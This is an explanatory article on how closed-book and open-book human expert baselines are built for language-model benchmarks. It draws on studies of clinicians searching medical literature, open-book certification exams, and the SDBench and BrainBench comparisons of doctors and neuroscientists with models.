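# Closed-book and open-book human expert baselines for language models: how they are built and what they show

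## The two baselines and the comparisons they allow

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare language models. A human expert baseline is the score that qualified people get on the same questions, which researchers compare with the model's score. In a closed-book baseline, the experts answer from memory alone. In an open-book baseline, they may use sources such as web search, databases, textbooks or documents that the researchers supply. The choice of baseline affects the measured gap between the model and the experts, and it can change which of them scores higher.

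A model's score means little without a human score for comparison. If a model gets 70% on a set of questions about drug interactions, it is a poor stand-in for hospital pharmacists who get 95%, but if they get 40%, the questions are very hard and the model is well ahead of the profession. The comparison also depends on who counts as qualified. A specialist has trained in the exact field of the question, a generalist is a professional in the wider field, and a non-specialist lacks that training.

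Many benchmarks have no human score. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks of questions about images and found no human baseline in 52 of them. They then gave 960 such questions to people and to 20 models. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The participants were not specialists, and looking at pictures is quite different from clinical or scientific judgement, but expert scores also depend on the conditions of the test, including access to sources. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the baseline test, their qualifications and the resources they could use.

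### From examinations to question answering

The terms "open-book" and "closed-book" come from schools. *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* (Ahmed, Khayal and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-book examination as one where students may refer to authorised materials, which can include class notes, textbooks or the internet. A closed-book examination allows none of these. People have compared the two for at least a century. *A Study in Examination Methods* (Lapp, 1925) describes an experiment in which two groups of physics students heard the same lectures, studied the same textbook and wrote the same examinations, one group with books and notes and the other with no help. Time magazine reported that the University of Chicago also tried open-book tests in the 1930s.

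It is still debatable whether closed-book and open-book tests measure the same ability. Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues (2024), in *STEM exam performance*, pooled eight studies of university students and found that open-book marks were 5.9 points higher on average, though results varied widely between studies. They infer that the formats probably test different competencies. Cade, Riou and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of open and closed book test for admission in medical school*, found that half of the students in the top fifth on closed-book marks fell outside the top fifth on an open-book test. The open-book test also covered another subject and used longer, more involved questions, so access to books may not explain the change in ranking.

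Question-answering research borrowed the terms "open-book" and "closed-book" from exams. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, modeled a benchmark on the open-book exam, with 1,326 elementary science facts as the book. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used "closed-book question answering" for the case where a model receives only the question. They compared it with two easier tasks. In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage containing the answer. In open-domain question answering, which they liken to an open-book exam, the model can search a collection but must find the passage itself. Their largest model, with about 11 billion parameters, correctly answered 35.2% of one set of real web queries from memory, compared with 41.5% for the best system in their comparison that could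 look things up.

For a model, closed-book means answering from its trained weights, without search or supplied documents. The knowledge it can recall this way is called parametric knowledge. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a more recent closed-book benchmark, meant for models running without any tools. A model's recall is only loosely comparable to a person's memory, because it depends heavily on how often the answer appeared in the training text. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested small models whose training data is public. In all but the smallest, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five.

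Open-book covers a wider range of arrangements. A model may run its own web searches, or separate software may handle retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and passing them to the model. In the most extreme arrangement, the oracle condition, researchers give the model the exact document that contains the answer, so it doesn't need to search. Vosoughi, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *OPENXRD*, where they paired each of 217 crystallography questions with a short passage explaining the relevant concept without giving away the answer. GPT-4.5 drafted the passages, and doctoral students in the field corrected them. The researchers treated a model's score with these passages as an upper bound on what it could reach with a real search system. They also subtracted each model's closed-book score from its open-book score. This difference is the access gain, and it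 can be calculated the same way for a person or a group.

### Four comparisons

The capability gap is the model's score minus the human score, so it is positive when the model scores higher. Because the model and the humans can each work with or without sources, there are four possible gaps for each set of questions, though studies rarely measure all four.

| | Model without sources | Model with sources |
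|---|---|---|
| Human without sources | Which side knows more by heart? | Does a model that can look things up beat a professional who cannot? |
| Human with sources | Can the model's memory stand in for a professional who looks things up? | Which side answers better when both can look things up? |

The model and the experts have equal access to information only when both can use sources or neither can. In the other two comparisons, the gap reflects both the difference in ability and the benefit of the sources that one side had. These comparisons can still be the right choice. For example, a clinic considering whether a chatbot without search could replace its reference works needs to compare the chatbot with staff who can use those works. But the results are misleading if read as a measure of knowledge alone. A model may beat experts working from memory because it has stored more facts,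 or only because it could use a search engine.

Even when both the expert and the model have sources, their access can still vary considerably. It depends on whether the specialist has a subscription database and an afternoon or a public search engine and two minutes, and on whether the model receives the right passage or has to search for it.

### Recall, finding and reading

In an open-book test, a person or model may already know the answer. Otherwise they have to find a source that contains it and read it correctly. Question-answering systems once had separate components for finding and reading. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) introduced DrQA, in which a Document Retriever picked a few Wikipedia articles and a Document Reader looked for the answer in them. According to *Training a Ranking Function for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2018), the reader gave exactly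 the right answer 69.5% of the time when it received the right paragraph and 27.1% when the system had to find that paragraph. Some of the drop comes from articles the retriever missed, and some from the harder job of picking one paragraph out of several articles.

A simple accounting formula puts the routes together:

open-book accuracy = k(1 − l) + (1 − k) · f · u

Here k (recall) is the share of questions answered correctly from memory, which is also the closed-book score, and l is the share of those correct answers lost because a source misleads the reader. Of the remaining 1 − k, the questions not answered correctly from memory, f (finding) is the share for which the person or model finds the right source, and u (reading) is the share of found sources that they read correctly.

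The numbers below are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented example | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| k, correct from memory | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| l, lost by being misled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| f, right source found | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| u, found source read correctly | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Closed-book score | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Kept from memory, k(1 − l) | 39.2% | 67.9% |
| Added from sources, (1 − k) · f · u | 43.2% | 24.2% |
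| Open-book score | 82.4% | 92.1% |

The gap between the same model and the same expert depends on which of them has sources. The model leads by 30 points when both are closed-book and by about 10 when both are open-book. It leads by 52 points when only the model has sources and trails by about 12 when only the expert does.

The model's lead shrinks because sources can only add answers that a side did not already have, and the expert is missing twice as many. If both sides had the expert's values of l, f and u, the open-book gap would be the difference in k multiplied by (1 − l − f · u), which is 0.30 × 0.26, or just under 8 points. The remaining 2 points come from the model being somewhat better at finding and reading sources. If it were worse at these, with f · u at about 0.48 instead of 0.81, it would only tie with the expert. In an oracle condition f is 1 for both, and with the other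 values unchanged the expert scores 93.2% and the model 96.4%, so the scores no longer reflect most of the difference between them.

Published scores show a similar pattern between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately on recall, search and faithfulness to a supplied document. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on recall and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%, a difference of about 46 points. On search they scored 83.8% and 73.2%, a difference of about 11 points. The tests use different questions, so these figures are not access gains, and the questions may explain part of the narrowing. Still, a model can be weaker than another on one skill and stronger on a different one, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was when it scored 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro on search and 5 points above it on faithfulness.

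Researchers can estimate the terms for a real model by changing what they supply to it. A closed-book run gives k, and an oracle run removes the finding step. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI agents that answer from stored records of earlier work. When the agents searched those records as usual, they fell 45 points short of a perfect score on average. Supplying the correct stored passages recovered 36 of those points, so most of the shortfall came from failing to find the right passages.

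The term l is easy to forget because people expect sources to do no harm. If every supplied document is irrelevant, f is zero and the formula reduces to k(1 − l). Gu and colleagues tested this case on a model with 1.9 billion parameters. Its accuracy on web queries fell from 22.6% with no document to 19.4% with one irrelevant document, which puts l at about 14%. The model is very small, so this figure should not be applied to current ones. Instructions also affect l. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model was about six points more accurate with no documents than with the ones its search system returned. With the documents, it missed eight questions that it had answered correctly from memory, including which team Colin Kaepernick played for, because the search had not found the answers and the researchers had told the model to answer only from the documents. Experts in an open-book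 test can usually consult sources without having to ignore what they know.

### What the formula leaves out

The most obvious omission is guessing. On questions with four options, random guesses are right a quarter of the time, so an expert who knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40% on average. That is the same k as the expert in the example, with half the knowledge. The number of options can therefore change a baseline substantially. When Kang and colleagues asked people 192 of their questions, first with two options and then with the original two to five, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points, depending on the viewing condition.

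The formula also ignores time. It treats each question independently, but in a timed test a long search on one question leaves less time for the others, which lowers f and perhaps k. In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021) compared second-year medical students who sat a closed-book exam in 2019 with the following year's students, who could use the internet. Both groups had about a minute per question, and the school warned the second group that looking things up could take up time. The mean score was 72.1% closed-book and 85.7% open-book, on mostly different questions. Scores were about 16 points higher with the internet on factual recall questions and 14 points higher on questions requiring understanding or application, so a single f and u for a whole test average over different kinds of question.

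Reading also depends on memory. Gu and colleagues gave the same 1.9-billion-parameter model passages that contained the answers. It answered 74.0% of questions correctly when the answer had also appeared in its training data and 68.0% when it had not. A specialist probably has a similar advantage over a non-specialist with the same page open. If so, u rises with k.

The formula fits worst where no single source answers the question. One question in the benchmark of Mihaylov and colleagues is which of four objects lets the most heat through. The book contains the fact that metal conducts heat, but the reader must also know that a steel spoon is metal. Supplying the relevant book fact raised a model's accuracy by only 5%. Supplying the additional fact as well raised it to 76%, still well below the human score of roughly 92%, so part of the difficulty was combining the two facts. A search can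 also return the expected passage and still fail. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) covers questions that need several steps. The retrieved passage lacked the necessary fact in 27.3% of steps, and searching again barely helped in those cases.

Finding all the relevant sources gets harder as their number grows. If a question needs three documents and a hypothetical expert finds each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, the expert finds all three only 51% of the time. Evidence synthesis, as in a systematic review, means finding several studies, appraising them and combining them into one answer. This is harder still because the studies may conflict, some may be badly done, and the answer may become clear only after someone weighs them against each other.

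## What looking things up adds to a professional's score

Long before anyone compared people with language models, medical researchers measured how much looking things up improved clinicians' scores. They asked clinicians a set of questions, let them search, and then asked the same questions again. Comparing each clinician's answers before and after searching shows how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. The gain is the difference between the two.

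### Clinicians before and after a search

In *Factors associated with success in searching MEDLINE and applying evidence*, Hersh, Crabtree and colleagues (2002) tested 45 medical students and 21 nurse practitioner students. Each had two sessions to answer five questions from a pool of 20, using a university library's collection and MEDLINE, a large index of medical journal articles. The medical students' scores rose from 32.3% correct before searching to 51.6% after, while the nurse practitioner students' scores rose from 31.7% to 34.7%.

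Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005), in *Do online information retrieval systems help experienced clinicians answer clinical questions?*, gave eight clinical scenarios to 44 doctors and 31 senior nurses, who had 17 years of experience on average. Their search system covered PubMed (a free way to search MEDLINE), clinical guidelines and selected journals. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* reports that the clinicians were allowed 80 minutes in all and asked to spend no more than ten on any question. They took about six minutes per question, and their share of correct answers rose from 29% before searching to 50% after.

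McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) let 23 physicians use whichever online sources they preferred. The physicians spent 13 minutes on each question, about twice as long as Westbrook's clinicians. According to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, they had 18 of 46 answers right before searching and 19 after.

McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) reported a later, larger experiment with better controls in *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*. They asked 110 primary care physicians 14 yes-or-no questions about treatments. Each physician then searched PubMed, with no time limit, for four of the questions, normally two they had got right and two they had got wrong, without knowing which were which. Afterwards the physicians answered all 14 again. Half of the physicians' searches went through a filter for well-designed studies, which made no significant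 difference.

The table breaks down the results of the four studies. In the accounting formula, l is the share of right answers lost and f · u is the share of wrong answers corrected.

| Study | Correct before | Correct after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hersh and colleagues | 32% | 46% | about 33% | about 36% |
| Westbrook and colleagues | 29% | 50% | about 24% | about 39% |
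| McKibbon and Fridsma | 39% | 41% | about 28% | about 21% |
| McKibbon and colleagues | 50% | 60% | 18% | 39% |

For the three older studies, these columns are based on rates that McKibbon and colleagues quote. The share of all answers that went from right to wrong was 10.5% in Hersh's study, 7% in Westbrook's and 11% in McKibbon and Fridsma's. McKibbon and colleagues' references for the first two figures are inconsistent, so those rows are less certain.

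### How searching can lower a score

Clinicians who had the right answer gave it up surprisingly often, between a fifth and a third of the time, though many of those answers were probably guesses. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) describe a similar experiment with 16 questions and note that their participants' score of 31% before searching was about what chance would give. Someone who has guessed correctly has little reason to stick with the answer, so l probably overstates how often sources mislead people who know the answer.

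Some answers also change without any searching. McKibbon and colleagues had their physicians answer ten of the 14 questions twice without searching in between. The physicians abandoned about 6% of their right answers and corrected about 9% of their wrong ones, and their overall score barely moved. Without this check, all the changes would have looked like effects of PubMed.

The gain from access also depends on the starting score. The baseline here was 50% because each physician searched on equal numbers of questions they had answered right and wrong. Their score on all 14 questions was 62.3%. From that baseline, if physicians had lost right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, searching would have added about 3 points instead of 10. At about 68% it would have added nothing, and above that it would have lowered the score. Real experts with high scores would probably lose fewer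 right answers, because fewer of those answers would be guesses. Still, the gain on an easy set of questions is a poor guide to the gain on a hard set.

*Investigating the role of internet-based educational application in the dental sciences* reports a fall in scores. After clinicians and students searched the internet, 30.5% of answers changed from right to wrong and only 12.8% from wrong to right, which lowers the score from about 58% to 41%. The researchers seem to have wanted supporting evidence for the second answer, so stricter marking may explain part of the fall.

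These experiments are easy to misread when the two tests contain different questions. In *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* (2011), Krause, Moscati and colleagues gave 33 trainee emergency doctors 71 open-ended questions and told them to answer only if they would act on the answer with a patient. From memory, the residents got 32% right and 28% wrong, and marked 40% as unsure. A week later they used Google on the questions they had missed or been unsure about, and got 59% right and 33% wrong, with 8% unsure. Wrong answers on this smaller, harder set fell from about 41% to 33%. Krause and colleagues concluded that wrong answers had increased, but the original 28% was a share of all the questions. Unsure answers also fell, though the residents were still wrong on a third of these questions after being told to answer only when confident.

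This design also could not show whether searching would have led the residents to change correct answers to wrong ones, because they never searched for the questions they had got right. Their open-book score would have been at most about 72%, which assumes they kept all of their correct answers.

### Open-book certification exams

Professional exams provide a different kind of evidence, from much larger groups with much less time per question. In 2016, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies doctors in the United States, ran a randomized trial to see whether it could let them use a reference work. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) assigned 825 physicians to take the same exam either closed-book or with UpToDate, an online clinical reference. In each group, some physicians had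 the usual time and others had 15 minutes more.

Physicians with UpToDate spent an average of 110 seconds per question, and those without it spent 79. Physicians with access opened the reference for 45% of the 120 questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If all the extra time went on those questions, each lookup took a little over a minute, compared with about six minutes per question for Westbrook's clinicians.

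Questions separated strong and weak physicians slightly better on the open-book exam than on the closed-book one. Their average discrimination, which measures this, was 0.39 with the reference and 0.34 without it. Kuehn (2017), covering the trial for Medscape, reports that more skilled physicians benefited more from access. ABIM (2017) expected little effect on the pass rate. The exam did not count towards certification, so the physicians may not have tried as hard as usual. ABIM also employed three of the four researchers and was already planning to allow reference resources in its exams. *Physician Driven Change* (Lipner, 2018) reports that ABIM introduced UpToDate into its real exams in 2018 and that more than 4,000 physicians took them that spring.

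On another board's exam, physicians with access to references scored clearly higher. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References on a Maintenance of Certification* covers 546 physicians who took a subspecialty exam between 2013 and 2016. Adjusted for scores on an earlier certification exam, the average was 534 on the exam's scale with references and 473 without. Physicians with references were also about 13 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

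Research on students is harder to apply to a benchmark. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies, 30 of which reported exam performance. On balance the results favored closed-book exams, particularly when students had prepared more for them. This contrasts with the 5.9-point open-book advantage that Mizori and colleagues found. Recent results also differ. *Comparison of Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations and Nursing Students’ Perceptions* (Joseph, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found an average mark of 13 with books and 10 without, in groups of 30. Davies and colleagues, whose second-year medical students did much better with the internet, had earlier found no change in the median mark when final-year students at the same school switched to an open-book exam.

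Preparation probably explains some of the disagreement. Students who know they can bring books may study less, which lowers k while the books add answers. Even among the physicians in the ABIM trial, 43% said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam. Experts recruited for a benchmark normally can't study for it, so the before-and-after experiments are a better guide to their access gain.

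### Why the gain varies

Search time has an obvious effect, but its size is hard to measure. Van der Vegt and colleagues gave 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses three, six or nine minutes to search for the answer to each question. After each question, the participants rated whether the time had been enough.

| Time pressure reported | Correct before | Correct after | Access gain |
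|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 points |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 19.6 points |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 28.6 points |

Participants who felt rushed also changed more right answers to wrong ones. However, the table groups answers by how rushed people felt, and a person who quickly finds a clear answer is likely to say there was plenty of time. The 18-point difference between the top and bottom rows therefore partly reflects how hard the answers were to find. Comparing the three time limits directly would give a cleaner estimate.

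These participants had to search for every question. The ABIM physicians could choose whether to use the reference, and more than half the time they didn't open it. When people must search for every question, misleading sources can change more of the answers they already had right, so scores may rise less than when people look up only the answers they doubt.

Search skill seems to matter less than one might expect. In the study by Hersh and colleagues, medical and nurse practitioner students were about equally good at retrieving relevant articles, yet the medical students gained 19 points and the nurse practitioner students gained 3. How well a student retrieved relevant articles was also not associated with whether the answer was right. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how well they could use an article once they had it, which is u in the formula. Experience with MEDLINE's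 features was associated with better answers, but so was having the right answer before searching.

Knowing the subject also helps people search. *The Influence of Medical Expertise and Information Search Skills* compared medical students and residents with computer science students, who were better at searching but knew less medicine. The medical group found more relevant information and used more credible sources. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the emergency residents who did best from memory also tended to do best with Google. Non-specialists with a search engine may therefore not be a good substitute for specialists with one.

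Access to sources created a gap between two groups of Hersh's students, but it can also narrow one. Westbrook's doctors and nurses scored differently before searching, but afterwards there was no significant difference between them.

People are also slow to give up their first answer. Lau and Coiera (2007), in *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, reanalyzed six of the eight scenarios from Westbrook's experiment and found that the answer a clinician held before searching strongly influenced the answer afterwards. They found the same among 227 undergraduates who searched for answers to consumer health questions. They interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to judge new evidence in light of an existing belief. Anchoring may not explain the whole effect, because clinicians who started out right may also have known more and read the evidence better. *How do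 clinicians search for and access biomedical literature* also reports that clinicians who had opened the same document did not necessarily reach the same answer.

The gain also depends on how directly a source answers the question. McKibbon and colleagues based each question on a recent systematic review with a definite answer, so for most questions one article would have been enough. The physicians often relied on weaker articles. Only about a third of the treatment reviews they picked as best supporting their answers met the researchers' standards for sound methods. In a reference such as UpToDate, much of this selection is already done. These experiments don't show much about the gain when the answer is spread over several studies.

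The closed-book condition may be the wrong baseline for measuring what a particular tool adds. In *MEDLINE for medical students searching for the right answer*, students judged nine clinical scenarios using traditional sources, either alone or with MEDLINE. Adding MEDLINE made no significant difference, though it might have helped students who had nothing else to consult.

The three older studies in the first table had gains of roughly 2, 14 and 21 points, though McKibbon and colleagues describe a gain of about ten points as typical. If the only expert score for a benchmark is a closed-book score of 60%, adding ten points to estimate the open-book score could easily hide a lead by the experts or the model. Researchers have to measure the gain on the benchmark's own questions, with the same experts, tools and time limits as in the comparison.

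### How far the old results still apply

Search tools have changed a great deal since most of these studies were done. The studies from 2002, 2005 and 2006 tested the databases and websites of their day. Krause's residents used Google in 2007 and 2008, and the physicians in the 2013 study searched PubMed in the winter of 2011–12. Van der Vegt and colleagues published in 2020, but their search engine covered a fixed collection of articles from January 2014. In all of these experiments, people received lists of documents and had to find the answer in them. Their gains are therefore not reliable estimates for professionals with current tools, some of which write an answer directly. The findings about prior knowledge and first answers depend less on the search engine, but they also need checking with current tools.

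Answer keys also go out of date. Van der Vegt and colleagues took six of their questions from Westbrook's experiment. One of their example questions is whether a patient who had a heart attack two days ago can start nicotine replacement therapy, and the correct answer in their key is yes. For what appears to be the same question, Lau and Coiera give the original experiment's correct answer as no, because the treatment is contraindicated. The same answer would therefore be marked right in one study and wrong in the other.

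## Specialists and generalists answering from memory

In some prominent comparisons with language models, professionals answer from memory, so their scores leave out what they would gain from access to reference material. One example is Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which led to headlines in 2025 about an AI tool four times as accurate as doctors, including one on a Fortune report (Mikhail, 2025, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*).

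### How SDBench works

The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes accounts of difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, from the first symptoms to the final diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into exercises that a doctor or a model works through step by step. Each begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The doctor or model can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

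A separate language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, acts as the gatekeeper and answers the requests. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, but it releases a finding only when the participant asks for it, and it refuses vague requests. If the participant orders a test that isn't in the published case, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case. In early trials it replied that such results were unavailable, which revealed that the participant was on the wrong track.

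Nori and colleagues include a transcript of Microsoft's own system working on the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The system's first suspected diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and it ordered the relevant antibody level. The gatekeeper invented a normal result. The system then switched to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and ordered a biopsy with specific stains. The gatekeeper invented a biopsy report describing the same cells that the system had listed as proof of the disease. A doctor who never thinks of Erdheim-Chester disease is much less likely to order the tests that confirm it, so gaps in memory also reduce the evidence the doctor sees.

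Another OpenAI model, o3, grades each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3 on five, usually because they thought its grade was too strict. Grading errors are therefore too rare to explain the results.

SDBench's gatekeeper has the diagnosis and might leak it. A panel of physicians read 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had given the diagnosis away. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested for the same problem using the records of 27,489 emergency admissions. Giving the diagnosis to models that invent laboratory results had a negligible effect on how strongly those results pointed to it. The case description mattered much more. Four models diagnosed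 25.4% of patients correctly from information recorded on or before arrival, and 39.7% from summaries written afterwards in the style of such benchmarks. Hindsight accounts for at most this 14-point difference, because the arrival records also lacked the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside. SDBench's summaries also come from accounts written after the diagnosis was known, so its scores may be somewhat too high for both doctors and models.

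### The scores

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and the United Kingdom, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians worked on the 56 most recent cases, which the researchers had kept from the team developing Microsoft's system. They had no limit on time or tests. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. Each completed about 36 cases, for a total of 764 diagnoses.

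The models included o3 and GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, and Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The orchestrator has one model play five roles on an imaginary panel, such as proposing diagnoses, challenging them and controlling costs. Its most accurate version runs several panels and combines their answers.

| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
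| Physicians, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician scored 41%, still below GPT-4o. The models' scores cover all 304 cases and the physicians' only the 56 recent ones, but this doesn't explain the difference, because MAI-DxO with o3 scored 83.9% on those same 56 cases, 64 points above the average physician. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

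More testing doesn't explain much of the gap either. On its own, o3 spent more than twice as much as the physicians, but GPT-4o spent slightly less than they did and was more than twice as accurate. The physicians may have put in less effort because the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which took each of them about seven hours on average, and didn't tell them whether their answers were right. A doctor who hurries asks for less information, and these cases are very hard without it. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes a related test on 377 cases from the same series. Given only the first event in each case, o3 listed the right diagnosis among its possibilities just 27% of the time, and its accuracy rose with each further event.

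All of these models have since been superseded. Microsoft had not released SDBench when it published the results, so other researchers could not repeat the comparison with newer models or different physicians.

### The ban on looking things up

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside resource, mainly to prevent answer leakage. The original cases are online, and a search on a few distinctive symptoms could bring up the right one along with its diagnosis. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so a physician using one might pass on a language model's diagnosis. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) add that the physicians worked without colleagues or textbooks, and describe the purpose as "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

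The comparison was fair in that the models' basic prompt also allowed only questions, tests and a diagnosis. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy object that the doctors couldn't use textbooks or consult colleagues, as they normally would. They add that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions about human diagnostic ability, and that the journal picks its cases because they are unusual and difficult. Nori and colleagues concede much of this, calling their physician score a first-order approximation and acknowledging that physicians can use search engines, colleagues and textbooks in reality.

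The small sample is the weakest of these objections. A different group of 21 generalists might have averaged 15% or 30%, but chance seems very unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points. The choice of cases is a bigger problem for applying the result to ordinary patients. None of the patients in SDBench is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

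The accounting formula gives a rough estimate of how much the ban on sources might matter. To get from 19.9% to 83.9%, physicians would need to correct about 80% of their wrong answers, even if they kept all their right ones. In the four search experiments with clinicians, the highest share of wrong answers corrected was about 39%. At that rate, and still keeping all their right answers, the physicians would reach about 51%. This estimate is probably generous because most of those experiments asked narrower questions, although search tools have improved since. On these rough figures, sources would reduce the gap considerably but would not close it. An experiment that gave physicians search on cases from the same journal series provides a more direct estimate.

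### The missing specialists

The physicians were also all generalists, while the cases often need a specialist. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* mentions this limit and the ban on sources in a single sentence. Critics tend to treat the two as one problem, but they call for different tests. Giving the same generalists a search engine would show how much the ban hurt their performance, and testing specialists from memory would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of doctors.

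Nori and colleagues say they recruited only generalists because the cases cover so many kinds of disease, and that in practice these doctors might refer the harder ones. In their example, a primary care physician sees a patient with a complex, undiagnosed cancer, forms some first ideas and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. In SDBench, the primary care physician also has to order those tests and make the diagnosis.

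Adding specialists is difficult because sending each case to a doctor in the right field would reveal part of the answer. A rheumatologist, for example, would guess that the case involves the joints or the immune system. In a fairer design, the generalist would decide which specialist to consult, and the benchmark would charge for the consultation as it already does for tests. A wrong referral would then cost money and might not help with the diagnosis, as in a hospital.

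In the journal's cases, a physician at the conference also works through the possible diagnoses. Researchers could grade these discussions as a specialist baseline, but the physician hears an organised presentation and doesn't have to work out what to ask, so the score would be comparable only with models given the same presentation.

### One physician or a hospital team

These difficulties raise the question, which Nori and colleagues also ask, of whether a model should be compared with an individual physician or with a whole hospital team of generalists and specialists. Doctors specialize because medicine is too large for one person to master, but a model doesn't have to. King and Nori write that no single physician can cover the whole case series, which makes the physicians' low average less surprising.

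The right human baseline depends on what the score is for. In a remote clinic with one doctor, the alternative to the model is that doctor, with whatever reference works and telephone advice are available. A large hospital deciding whether to use a model for difficult cases needs to compare it with its own team. The 19.9% score doesn't quite fit either situation, since even the remote doctor can usually look something up.

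The hospital that treated the original patients would be the wrong team baseline. The journal selects cases that have an answer, so that hospital's success rate on them is close to 100%. A new team would have to work on the cases without knowing the outcome.

Such a team's accuracy is difficult to guess. If five physicians each had an independent 20% chance of the right diagnosis, at least one would be right in 67% of cases. But the team would still have to recognise which member was right, and doctors with similar training tend to miss the same diseases. A mixed team of specialists should do better than five generalists, because its members know different things.

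Microsoft's MAI-DxO is also called a panel, but all its members are the same model and so have the same knowledge. With o3 and no budget limit, the panel scored 81.9%, only about three points more than o3 alone. Since o3 alone already had most of the panel's lead over the physicians, the comparison was not simply a team against individuals.

### Neuroscientists predicting results

An earlier closed-book comparison used people closer to the field of the questions. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the Journal of Neuroscience published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the result changed, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions. Participants saw both versions and had to pick the real one.

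The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis had about ten years' experience on average and chose correctly 63.4% of the time. The 15 models averaged 81.4%. Random guessing gives 50%, so if the experts and models guessed at random whenever they couldn't identify the answer, the experts identified it without guessing for about 27% of the abstracts and the models for about 63%.

Luo and colleagues obtained the models' answers differently from the people's, by counting whichever version of the text was more predictable to a model as its choice. They found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. When they showed the models only the sentences containing the altered result, accuracy fell sharply, so the models were also using the background and methods. The models included Llama 2 and Mistral, and versions with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones.

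The experts took the test online without supervision, and a form at the end asked whether they had cheated. Luo and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted using outside resources, and dropped answers where the participant recognised the study. Someone who searched for an abstract and didn't admit it would probably have found the right answer and raised the human score. The gap between the models and experts working from memory alone may therefore be larger than the reported 18 points.

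BrainBench participants also rated their own expertise on each abstract. Accuracy was 66.2% among the top fifth of these ratings, less than three points above the average. If people judge their own expertise well, closer specialists would have made little difference. This may not carry over to SDBench, because a specialist may recognise a rare disease after seeing it once, while predicting a new result depends on patterns across many studies.

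The gap between people and models also depended on how the questions were worded. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* used a separate set of 100 BrainBench items written by GPT-4 because the gap was smaller on them, though the models were still clearly ahead.

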